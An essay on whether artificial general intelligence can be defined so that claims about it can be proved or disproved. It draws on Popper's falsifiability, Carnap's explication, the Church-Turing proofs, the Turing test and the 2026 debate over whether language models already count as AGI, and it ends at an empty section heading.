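# Can artificial general intelligence be defined so that claims about it can be proved or disproved?

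## What is being claimed when someone says AGI is possible, impossible or here

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine with the breadth of human intellectual ability. The name distinguishes it from narrow systems, which are very good at one thing. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein better than any human scientist, and the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* classes both systems as superhuman in their own domains, but not as AGI.

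People agree on little beyond that contrast. Some think nobody will ever build AGI, some expect it within a few years, and some say it already exists. They often mean different things by "AGI", and it is hard to tell how much they would still disagree if they meant the same thing.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races that the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He needed a name for software that could run a war economy without people. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace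 people in work such as running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analyzing intelligence data or planning a battle.

Hardly anyone noticed, and other people came up with the term again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for a good chess computer. He still has doubts about "general", because every real system is better at some problems than at others, and about "intelligence", because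 outside abstract mathematics nobody has a fully clear idea what it means.

The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on partly as a protest against other AI research, a use that didn't require a precise definition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that researchers adopted the term because their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and they wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's work.

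Three definitions show how widely the meaning of AGI varies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels in 2023. The entry level, "emerging AGI", is for systems at least equal to an unskilled human on a wide range of nonphysical tasks, and by their account ChatGPT had already reached it, as Scientific American reported. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's site, AGI is another name for superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans in all relevant or useful domains". Under that definition, even a machine that equalled the best human expert in every field would not be AGI.

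Part of the drift in meaning comes from conflating two scales. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can attempt, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but general, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). OpenAI's definition requires a high level of performance across a wide range of paid work, while DeepMind's lowest tier also requires a wide range but only a low level of performance.

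### Four claims that sound alike

"AGI can exist", "AGI cannot exist", "AGI will exist by 2030" and "this system is AGI" are logically different kinds of claim, and different observations count as evidence for or against each. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1935, the philosopher of science Karl Popper worked out most of what is needed to tell them apart.

The claim that AGI is possible is closest, in Popper's scheme, to a bare existence claim such as "there are white ravens", with no limit of place or time. Finding one white raven would verify that claim, but no number of black ones would refute it, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns, since failing to find one here leaves open that there is one elsewhere. "Possible" is weaker than "exists somewhere",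 because a machine might be possible and never get built. One working AGI would establish both that AGI exists and that it is possible, but seventy years of machines that fell short of AGI refute neither claim.

The claim that AGI is impossible means that no machine, anywhere or at any time, is an AGI. Popper observed that laws of nature have this form, and he restated the conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine". No amount of evidence can verify such a statement, for the same reason that none can refute a claim that something exists. But a single counterexample can refute it, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". On Popper's view, then, the claim that AGI is impossible is scientific, provided that some possible observation would count as refuting it.

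Adding a date turns an existence claim into a forecast that can fail. A forecast of AGI by the end of 2030 is wrong if none exists by then, but this would be hard to confirm because an AGI might be in a laboratory that nobody has inspected. It is safer to forecast that someone will have publicly verified an AGI by the end of 2030, and forecasts of that form for earlier years have already failed. Such a failure shows that the date was wrong, but not whether AGI is possible. A claim that a system built to a particular specification will be an AGI can also be refuted.

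An arrival claim, that a particular system is AGI, can be hard to settle even though, unlike the other claims, it concerns a system that people can already test. It also has the widest implications, since if it is true then AGI is possible, the universal denial is false and every forecast that AGI would arrive by a later date is correct. OpenAI came close to making such a claim in September 2026, when it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model GPT-6 Astra. Musser found that experts disagreed for reasons that further testing of Astra would not remove. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first language models: "We got AGI when we started to have language." In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that these models qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system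 would not have to take in the whole internet or spend vast computing power on a simple question. Because they use different criteria, the two men could watch the same model do the same things and disagree about whether it is AGI.

Each of these routes requires recognizing a case when one appears. This is easy with ravens, because anybody with normal eyesight can tell a white one from a black one. Popper's own example of a harder search is the chemical element hafnium. Chemists had reason to think that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but all attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. They could not work out what to look for from the bare statement that it existed. Readers of the claim "There will be an AGI" are in much the same position until somebody adds what an AGI would do that other machines would not.

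Recognition also involves some agreement among judges. A supposed counterexample may be a measurement error, but the claim that it is an error may also be disputed, and so on without end. Popper therefore accepted that researchers must at some point decide, by convention, to accept an observation. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, as revised in October 2025, provides for such a decision. An expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights depend on the outcome. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the problem of how the panel will decide.

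If the criterion stays loose, people can protect their claims by adjusting it. Popper discussed philosophers who made the melting point of lead part of its definition. For them, no experiment could show that lead melts at some other temperature, because a metal that did so would not be lead. People can protect the claim that machines cannot be generally intelligent in the same way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine crosses the border of "real intelligence", people redraw the border and call the task mechanical. Sometimes they do so because they have learned something, as when chess turned out to be playable by a machine that could do little else. But if someone would redraw the border after every success, no machine could refute their claim, and they are no longer saying anything about machines. A company that relaxes its definition of AGI until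 its latest product fits makes the same mistake in support of the opposite claim.

### What a definition can and cannot do

The concept of AGI can't be falsified, and neither can the concept of a chair, because only statements can be true or false. Statements that use the term "AGI", such as the dated forecasts above, can be tested. People sometimes complain that AGI is unfalsifiable, but the separate complaint that the term is vague is more serious.

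The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of definition that matter here. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning. If a writer decides that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, nobody can object that the writer is mistaken about raimexes. A descriptive definition is meant to fit the way people already use a word, so it can be wrong, and a counterexample from ordinary usage counts against it. The third kind, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, falls between these two. It takes an inexact concept, keeps its central uses and makes the rest more precise for a particular purpose.

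Anyone can stipulate a definition, which makes stipulation risky in an argument about what is possible. "Raimexes are rational" is certain only because "raimex" was defined that way. Similarly, if someone defines general intelligence so that it requires a living body, it follows that no computer program has it, but that conclusion is not evidence about what programs can do. The weakness of a descriptive definition of AGI is that it has to follow usage. Usage is split between OpenAI's sense, DeepMind's ladder and superintelligence, so an accurate definition would be a list of meanings.

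Most serious proposals are therefore best read as explications. Carnap held that an explication is neither correct nor incorrect, since the original concept was too inexact for anything to match it exactly. He judged an explication by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and, least important, its simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives "planet" as a successful example. Astronomers kept finding bodies similar to the nine known planets and had no agreed rule for what to call them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a planet, although Pluto itself had not changed and the older, looser definition had not been false. Astronomers now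 had conditions they could apply to the next object and expect to agree on the result.

A definition of AGI should be testable, meaning that it gives conditions competent judges could apply to a given system and reach the same verdict. A testable definition may still fail to capture what people mean by AGI. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. The objection has some force here. "Scores above 90 on the following exam" would be exact, but few people who hope for AGI or fear it have an exam score in mind. "As intelligent as a person" is close to what they do have in mind, but judges could argue for years about whether a system meets that description.

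### Proof, evidence and conditions

In these debates, "prove" can also mean either to deduce a conclusion or to support it with evidence. A host with thirteen guests and twelve chairs can deduce, without trying any seating plans, that the guests cannot each have a separate chair. In a deductive proof like this, if the premises are true, the conclusion cannot be false. Someone who has seen a thousand swans, all of them white, has evidence that all swans are white, but the next swan may be black. Philosophers disagree about what such evidence can show. Hans Reichenbach held that it could make a general statement more or less probable, while Popper thought it could not.

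A universal denial of AGI would need the first kind of support, because no record of failed machines covers machines that nobody has built yet. But the seating argument works only because everyone knows what counts as a guest, a chair and a separate seat. If two guests may share a chair, the conclusion no longer follows. Likewise, a proof that AGI is impossible would apply only to AGI as its premises define it, just as mathematicians in the 1930s had to define computation before they could prove that it cannot solve some problems. The proof would not establish whether its premises describe real machines.

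How complete the definition has to be depends on what someone wants to show. A necessary condition is one that must be met, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives an example of each. Oxygen is necessary for human life but far from sufficient. Being born within the sound of Bow Bells is sufficient, by the traditional definition, to make someone a Cockney. It is also necessary, since nobody born elsewhere counts as one.

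An impossibility proof needs only a necessary condition, not a full definition. If every AGI must have some property and no machine can have it, then no machine can be an AGI. But people may dispute whether the property is necessary. For example, the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Her reason is that different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. If "general" means good at everything, her point rules out both AGI and human general intelligence. Anyone who thinks that people do have general intelligence will reply that being good at everything is not a necessary condition.

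A claim that AGI has arrived needs a sufficient condition instead. Its defender has to name something that Astra or a later system does and persuade doubters that doing it is enough. Agüera y Arcas proposes open-ended competence gained through language, but Bach in effect denies that this is enough. Refuting a forecast that AGI will exist by a given date again takes a necessary condition, because the critic has to show that every candidate system on that date lacks something an AGI must have. A complete definition would supply both kinds of condition, and some researchers are now trying to provide one as a scored test.

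There are three main positions on whether AGI must be defined before claims about it can be judged. The first is that nobody can prove AGI impossible without a testable definition, because it would be unclear what the proof ruled out. The second is that a definition becomes unnecessary once machines outperform people on every test, because skeptics could no longer name an ability that machines lack. The third is that "AGI" has no single testable meaning, so a claim that it is possible, impossible or here can be judged only after the speaker has chosen one.

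## The case that an impossibility proof needs a testable definition

People who want a definition first are not claiming that AGI is possible, only that nobody can yet prove it impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An impossibility proof shows that no member of a stated class has a stated property.
2. Anyone who offers such a proof must therefore specify both the class and the property.
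3. People who use the term "AGI" in the ordinary way specify neither.
4. So nobody can yet prove that AGI, in the ordinary sense, is impossible.

The class of systems might be programs for digital computers, systems that learn from data, or every physical machine, including one grown from living nerve cells. The property is equally unclear. OpenAI's charter is more specific than most, but it doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, or whether "economically valuable work" means today's jobs or those that remain after machines have changed the economy. Researchers have written exact definitions, such as the one in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), but few people have any of these in mind when they call AGI impossible.

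The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argued that disagreement about what intelligence is had caused "endless circular and often fruitless arguments". He compared AI with set theory, where the loose idea of a set led to a contradiction, Russell's paradox, and mathematicians fixed the problem by agreeing on exact axioms. He found no convincing argument against AGI and thought that calling something impossible without strong evidence was close to unscientific. He was not neutral, since he had his own formal definition to promote. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues more narrowly that anyone who wants to repair one published proof must first define "human-like" precisely.

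Some writers on internet forums have asked for a standard list of testable definitions before people argue any further about timelines, meaning forecasts of when AGI will arrive. One of them had met people who said that AGI would never exist, because even a machine that could do everything a human can do would not be "truly" general. He had met others who said it already existed in the form of Gato, a 2022 Google DeepMind system that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Both groups might expect the same things from the next few years and still give opposite answers about timelines.

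A forum writer wanted a test that no AGI could fail and nothing else could pass. A professor suggested that an AGI should be able to replace people in more than half of all jobs. The forum writer objected that no single person could do that, so a machine as capable as any one human would fail the test. His own draft list of standards ranged from beating chance on a multiple-choice test to performing every intellectual task that any human can, and ended with "Impossible AGI", which no silicon machine could ever meet. Anyone who adopts that last standard can easily prove AGI impossible, but only because the definition already assumes it.

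Some people who argue for impossibility accept premise 2 in practice. *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a forum post that offers a formal proof, begins by defining AGI as an algorithmic system with "universal cognitive competence". *What Russell's Paradox Can Tell Us About Human-Level* complains that five AI practitioners might give six definitions, then takes "human-level intelligence" as their shared goal and calls it a logical impossibility. Readers can ask whether either meaning is the right one.

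### What Church and Turing had to define first

The best support for premise 2 comes from the history of logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no general method can decide whether a logical formula is provable. To prove this, they first had to define what counts as a method.

The mathematician David Hilbert had been asking for such methods since 1900, when he presented a list of unsolved problems in Paris. The tenth was to devise a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether an equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. By 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann wanted a much more general procedure that would work for every formula of what logicians now call first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". They called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and it is still known by its German name, the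 *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains why mathematicians wanted a decision method so badly. A mathematician who finds a proof is certain of the result, but one who fails to find a proof doesn't know whether none exists or he has missed it. With a decision method, he could determine mechanically whether there was a proof. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann compared such a method to the philosophers' stone.

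Logicians soon found methods for parts of the problem. The simplest part deals only with whole sentences and words such as "and", "or" and "not". It can be solved with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the component sentences and shows whether the formula is true in all of them. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim found a method for formulas about the properties of single things, but not relations between them. Paul Bernays, Moses Schönfinkel, Frank Ramsey and Kurt Gödel dealt with other parts. None of these logicians needed a definition of "method", because their colleagues could see that anyone could follow their written instructions without thinking and get the right answer.

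A negative answer was much harder to prove. By 1927 John von Neumann suspected that no general method existed, but admitted that there was "no clue whatsoever" how anybody would prove it. In 1928 G. H. Hardy told an audience of Cambridge mathematicians not to expect such a method. Jacques Herbrand also thought a solution unlikely, but noted that nobody had proved it impossible.

Mathematicians had an informal idea of an effective method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out in four conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake, can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The last condition is the vague one, because it does not settle what counts as insight. That didn't matter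 when somebody was looking at a truth table, but mathematicians could not calculate with such a condition when the claim was about every possible method.

Turing met the problem in 1935, in a Cambridge lecture by Max Newman. Newman later recalled describing a constructive process as purely mechanical, and perhaps adding that a machine could do it. Turing went on to ask what sort of machine. According to EBSCO, he needed a precise concept of "definite procedure", and the search for it led him to invent the Turing machine. This imaginary device has an endless paper tape, divided into squares, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner can change the symbol on the square, move the tape one square either way, and switch between a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules determines each step. Church used a different definition, based on functions calculable by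 repeated substitution, and Turing showed that the two definitions pick out the same functions.

Once there is a definition, the central argument takes only a few lines. In the form that textbooks now use, it concerns halting, that is, whether a machine eventually stops:

1. Suppose there were a machine H that could take the rule table of any machine, together with an input, and always answer correctly whether that machine would halt.
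2. Then somebody could build a machine D that takes a rule table, uses H to find out whether the machine with that table would halt when given its own table as input, and does the opposite. If H answers "halts", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D halts.
3. Now give D its own table. If D halts, H must have answered that it would run forever, and if D runs forever, H must have answered that it would halt. H is wrong either way, so there is no such machine.

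Turing's own version concerned whether a machine would ever print the symbol 0. He showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable if and only if the machine eventually prints 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore decide which machines print 0, and he had shown that no machine can do that.

This proof would not work without the definition. D can receive a description of itself only because every Turing machine has a finite table that fits on a tape, which "any method whatever" lacks. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 originally applied to one particular system of logic. To extend it to every formal system with enough arithmetic, he needed a general definition of a formal system, and he credited Turing's work with supplying it. In 1970, mathematicians used the 1936 definition to complete the proof that Hilbert's tenth problem has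 a negative answer.

The asymmetry arises because a vague word has clear cases and doubtful ones. Someone who wants to prove that a method exists can pick a clear case, such as a truth table, which logicians all accepted as a method, and ignore the rest. Someone who wants to prove that no method exists has to rule out every case, including those nobody has thought of. In the same way, a machine that everyone in the dispute would call AGI would show that AGI is possible, even if nobody had defined it. But this only helps if such a machine exists, and people disagreed about whether Gato was AGI.

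Von Neumann and Hardy were right years before anyone could prove them right. A skeptic about AGI may likewise be right, and have good evidence, without a proof.

### One agreed condition is enough

Premise 2 is too strong, because a proof can start from a single necessary condition. Suppose, for example, that every AGI must be able to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can do this, and a digital computer can't calculate anything that a Turing machine can't. So no computer program would be an AGI, whatever else the definition required.

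Hardly anyone would accept that condition, because there is no sign that people can meet it either. If "universal cognitive competence" in *The Infinite Choice Barrier* means competence at every problem, it has the same weakness. Many more people would agree that an AGI must be able to learn an ordinary office job in a few weeks, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that no machine can. A convincing proof has to show that machines can't meet a condition that people clearly do meet.

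A similar shortcut works for the class. Nobody has to draw the exact boundary of what might count as an AGI if the proof covers a larger class that includes every candidate. The class of all Turing machines includes every program anybody will ever write. It does not obviously include a machine made of living nerve cells, so a skeptic who wanted to rule that out too would have to show that a Turing machine could imitate everything the cells do.

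Premise 2 should therefore require only that the prover specify one property that every AGI needs and a class wide enough to include every candidate. People who call AGI impossible usually specify less than that, so the conclusion still holds for most such claims. The exception is a skeptic who states a condition precisely, gets others to agree that it is necessary, and proves that no machine meets it.

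### Precise and testable

The demand for a *testable* definition also goes further than the argument supports. Church and Turing needed a precise definition, and a property can be precise even when there is no general test for it. Halting is such a property. Every machine either halts on a given input or does not. If it halts, anyone who waits long enough will see it stop, but if it is still running after a year, that doesn't show that it will run forever. For example, a short program could check the even numbers one by one, starting from 4, and halt if it found one that was not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether that program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove or disprove since 1742.

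A definition can also be testable but of little use in a proof. Forecasters have used a version of the Turing test in which expert judges question a machine and several people for at least two hours, while the people do their best to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the people. Competent judges could agree on whether a machine had passed, but a mathematician could deduce very little about which machines will pass, because the result depends on what seems human to the judges.

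Testability matters when somebody wants to apply a proof to real machines. Suppose a skeptic proves that no program can have a certain property, and an engineer then announces a program that has it. If the program passes a reliable test for the property, the proof contains a mistake or one of its premises is false. Without such a test, they can still check the steps of the proof, but they can't use the program to determine whether the proof is wrong.

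Real computers also differ from the machines in the theorems. A Turing machine has an endless tape, while a real computer has a fixed amount of memory and so a finite number of possible states. If a computer running without outside input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. In principle, then, one could decide whether any program on that computer halts by waiting for it to stop or repeat a state, though the wait could be longer than the age of the universe. The halting theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply directly to a laptop, and anyone who used a similar theorem against AGI would have to explain why the difference didn't matter.

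### Whether the definition fits the idea

Even a precise definition may define the wrong thing. Logicians nearly made this mistake in the 1920s. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the functions now called primitive recursive, which are built up from simple arithmetic by repeating steps a number of times fixed in advance. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that is not primitive recursive but that a person could still calculate by rote. If logicians had assumed that only primitive recursive functions could be calculated by rote, and had defined "method" accordingly, they could have validly proved that no method calculates Ackermann's function, even though a person could.

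The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that Turing's definition fits the informal idea. Church first presented his version as a definition, and the logician Emil Post objected that it was a hypothesis. Post wrote that disguising it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version.

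Turing's analysis of a human clerk who calculates by rote persuaded Gödel. The clerk can recognize only a finite number of different symbols and can see only a limited number of squares of paper at once. What the clerk does next depends on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind, and only a finite number of states of mind matter. Turing then showed that a machine could copy everything such a clerk does. Anyone who accepts his description of the clerk has to accept his definition of computability, but the description is open to doubt. Gödel later complained that Turing had ignored the fact that the mind is "constantly developing", so that the number of its states might have no limit.

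The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* also explains why the thesis is hard to prove. A logician can write down axioms about what a method is and prove the thesis from them, but must then show that the axioms fit the informal idea, which is the same problem again. Stephen Kleene concluded that nobody could prove the thesis, because the informal idea is vague. Saul Kripke disagreed and argued that a mathematical proof is possible. Most logicians have accepted the thesis on other grounds, including that every serious attempt to define an effective method has yielded the same set of functions. Georg Kreisel pointed out that all of these attempts might share a mistake, though that would be a strange coincidence given how different their starting points were.

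In Carnap's terms, Turing's definition of computability is a very successful explication, both exact and close to the idea people already had. A definition of AGI could easily be as exact, but it would be much harder to show that it was as close, because people who set out to define AGI have reached different definitions. DeepMind's researchers counted ChatGPT as an "emerging AGI", but nobody would have called it a superintelligence. Church's theorem about his own functions also held for Turing's machines because the two definitions were equivalent. These definitions of AGI are not equivalent, so a proof that no machine can be a superintelligence would not rule out DeepMind's lower levels of AGI.

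## The case that no definition is needed once machines outperform people

Disagreement over the definition of AGI would matter much less if one machine met all the definitions. People who think no definition is needed expect something like this to happen once a machine outperforms people at every task it is given.

### Turing's substitute question

Turing defined "method" exactly in 1936, but he declined to do the same for "thinking". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) said that an answer to "Can machines think?" should begin with definitions of "machine" and "think". But if the words' meanings depend on common usage, a Gallup poll would be the way to answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a closely related one about a game.

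In the first version of the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, a player declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and spends about 30 seconds adding two numbers but gets the answer wrong by 100.

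Unlike the question of whether machines can think, the question of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation allows a forecast that can fail. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the players apart after five minutes. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he thought a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand any chance with no questions barred. He also told listeners, "I don't really see that we need to agree on a definition at all," according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. But his two forecasts concern tests of very different difficulty, and somebody still has to decide how hard the questioning should be.

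Turing had made other decisions that usually go into a definition. He had the players type their messages because he did not want to penalize a machine for losing a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. He also had to specify what he meant by "machine", because otherwise a person whom biologists had grown from a single skin cell might have counted as one, and he settled on digital computers. So he specified the class of systems and used a test in place of the property.

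Turing also admitted that a machine might think so differently from a person that the interrogator would spot it at once. The Turing scholar Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, concludes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and so can't define it. If Copeland is right that success is sufficient, a machine's success would be enough to support a claim that artificial general intelligence has arrived.

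### The argument that AGI is already here

The fullest recent version of the case is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They answer yes, and claim that the large language models of the time were already AGI "by reasonable standards".

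They start from what they call a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". By this they mean that it must have both breadth, or abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, or strong performance in those areas. To judge how much of each is enough, they compare a system with paradigm cases that nearly everyone would accept, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes a passage in which they grant that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but add that people can recognize clear cases without one.

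People infer that a colleague understands something from what she says and does and from the problems she solves, without looking inside her head. The authors think machines can be judged the same way. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a rash, a fever and a cough may conclude that the patient has measles because measles would explain all three, although each symptom has other possible causes.

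Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how the authors sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, researchers in San Diego reported that judges in such a test took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The authors think the leading models have met the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because very few people meet it either.

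They spend much of their case rejecting requirements. They say a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people. To critics who say it needs a body, they reply that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. They compare language models, which other critics say don't form goals of their own, with the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers but only when asked. They also argue that it doesn't matter that language models need far more examples than a child does, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

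Chen and colleagues accuse skeptics of demanding more of machines than of people, and Belkin suggests that the subject is emotionally charged because it threatens the idea that humans are unique. Their complaint resembles Hofstadter's. But a skeptic's motives do not settle whether a requirement is reasonable, and critics make the opposite accusation. Marcus, writing with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. The early history gives this some support, because the machines Gubrud described in 1997 had to be able to run a factory or fly an airplane, and an oracle that only answers questions could do neither.

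### Whether they have done without a definition

Chen and colleagues say they use real and imagined cases, from Einstein to aliens to oracles, to "triangulate the contours of the concept" rather than stipulate a definition. A reader who quotes this passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), thinks that in practice they have defined human intelligence, roughly as the ability to do many different tasks that used to need a human.

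Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold, but they still rely on conditions. They reject two proposed necessary conditions, arguing that a mind needs neither a body nor goals of its own. They also propose a sufficient condition by arguing that breadth and depth are enough. In Carnap's terms, they have begun an explication but have not made it exact.

Clear cases can sometimes take the place of a definition, as truth tables once did for logicians, who all accepted them. Language models aren't a clear case for everybody. On Leiter's blog, the first commenter wrote that they had matched human intelligence for more than two years, and the second wrote "No, of course not." Chen and colleagues therefore have to argue that language models resemble people in the respects that matter, and choosing those respects is a large part of defining general intelligence.

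In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues first describe AGI by what humans can do and then call it an "anthropocentric bias" to expect a machine to control a body, which humans can do. The alien on the radio might be very intelligent and still unable to do almost everything a human can. Chen and colleagues could answer that controlling a body is not a *cognitive* task, but the philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to that word. If cognitive tasks are the ones that require intelligence, the definition is circular. Chen and colleagues avoid this circularity by listing the areas they have in mind, but then somebody has to defend the list.

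Feser also objects that nobody can detect intelligence without first saying what it is. He imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces clear evidence that he has found gold. Pyrite is yellow too, so the miner's definition can't show that he is right, even if he is. Feser argues that defining intelligence by tasks likewise fails to separate real intelligence from a good imitation. He holds that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He regards skill at mathematics or language as a result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

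Chen and colleagues can reject Feser's claim that a definition has to come first, because people could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone could define gold by its atomic number. Gold is heavier and softer, and it leaves a yellow streak on unglazed porcelain, where pyrite leaves a dark one. But people did need a test that pyrite would fail. Chen and colleagues likewise need a test that an imitation of intelligence would fail, and Feser doubts that any test of behavior can detect the imitation.

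### Whether behavior is good enough evidence

A thought experiment from 1956 supports his doubt. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a computer that passes Turing's test by looking up its answers in a table of every exchange possible in the time allowed. The table would be enormous but finite. The computer would converse perfectly, but it would only be searching a list, and hardly anyone would say that it thinks.

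Copeland's introduction points out that a definition of thinking would have to hold even in imaginary worlds where such a table is possible. Turing claimed only to have a test that works in this world, where nobody could store the table or search it in a reasonable time. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, says the table's size doesn't matter. He argues that once an unintelligent system can in principle give all the right answers, it is an open question how large such a system has to be, and that language models prove it can be much smaller than the universe. His claim about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The table does show that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, but they may still be good evidence of it.

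Maudlin has a better argument about the evidence. He accepts that people infer intelligence from behavior, but an inference to the best explanation should take account of everything they know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had spent years making things that look like apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, when a person answers a hard question without a phone, others know that a human brain produced the answer, and they know from their own case roughly what that involves. They also know that engineers built language models to produce such answers, so it isn't bias to treat a model's answer differently from a person's.

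Chen and colleagues could accept all of this and still defend their conclusion. If a model might only be repeating what it has read, solving problems that nobody had solved before is better evidence of intelligence than answering exam questions, and solving them in many fields makes imitation harder to believe as an explanation. Knowing how a system was made changes how much evidence people should ask for, but it doesn't make evidence impossible unless someone can show that no system of that kind could be intelligent.

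Feser rejects the idea of weighing explanations because he thinks he can show that computer programs only simulate intelligence. He compares them to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. That the pair only simulate magic follows from their methods, which are tricks, so nobody treats it as a hypothesis. He argues that programs respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they too can only simulate. But the comparison works only if his claim about programs is true, and that claim is an impossibility argument that needs its own defense. People also know how the magicians do their tricks, whereas Bergen told Johnson about language models, "we do not understand why we were successful."

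A reader of Feser's blog asked him whether there is anything computers will never do because it takes intelligence. If he named something, a test might one day prove him wrong. But if nothing qualifies, his view is compatible with a machine that does everything better than people, so no list of its achievements could change his mind. Supporters of the no-definition view expect to win the argument once skeptics can no longer name an ability that machines lack, but a skeptic like Feser does not have to name one.

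### When the weights stop mattering

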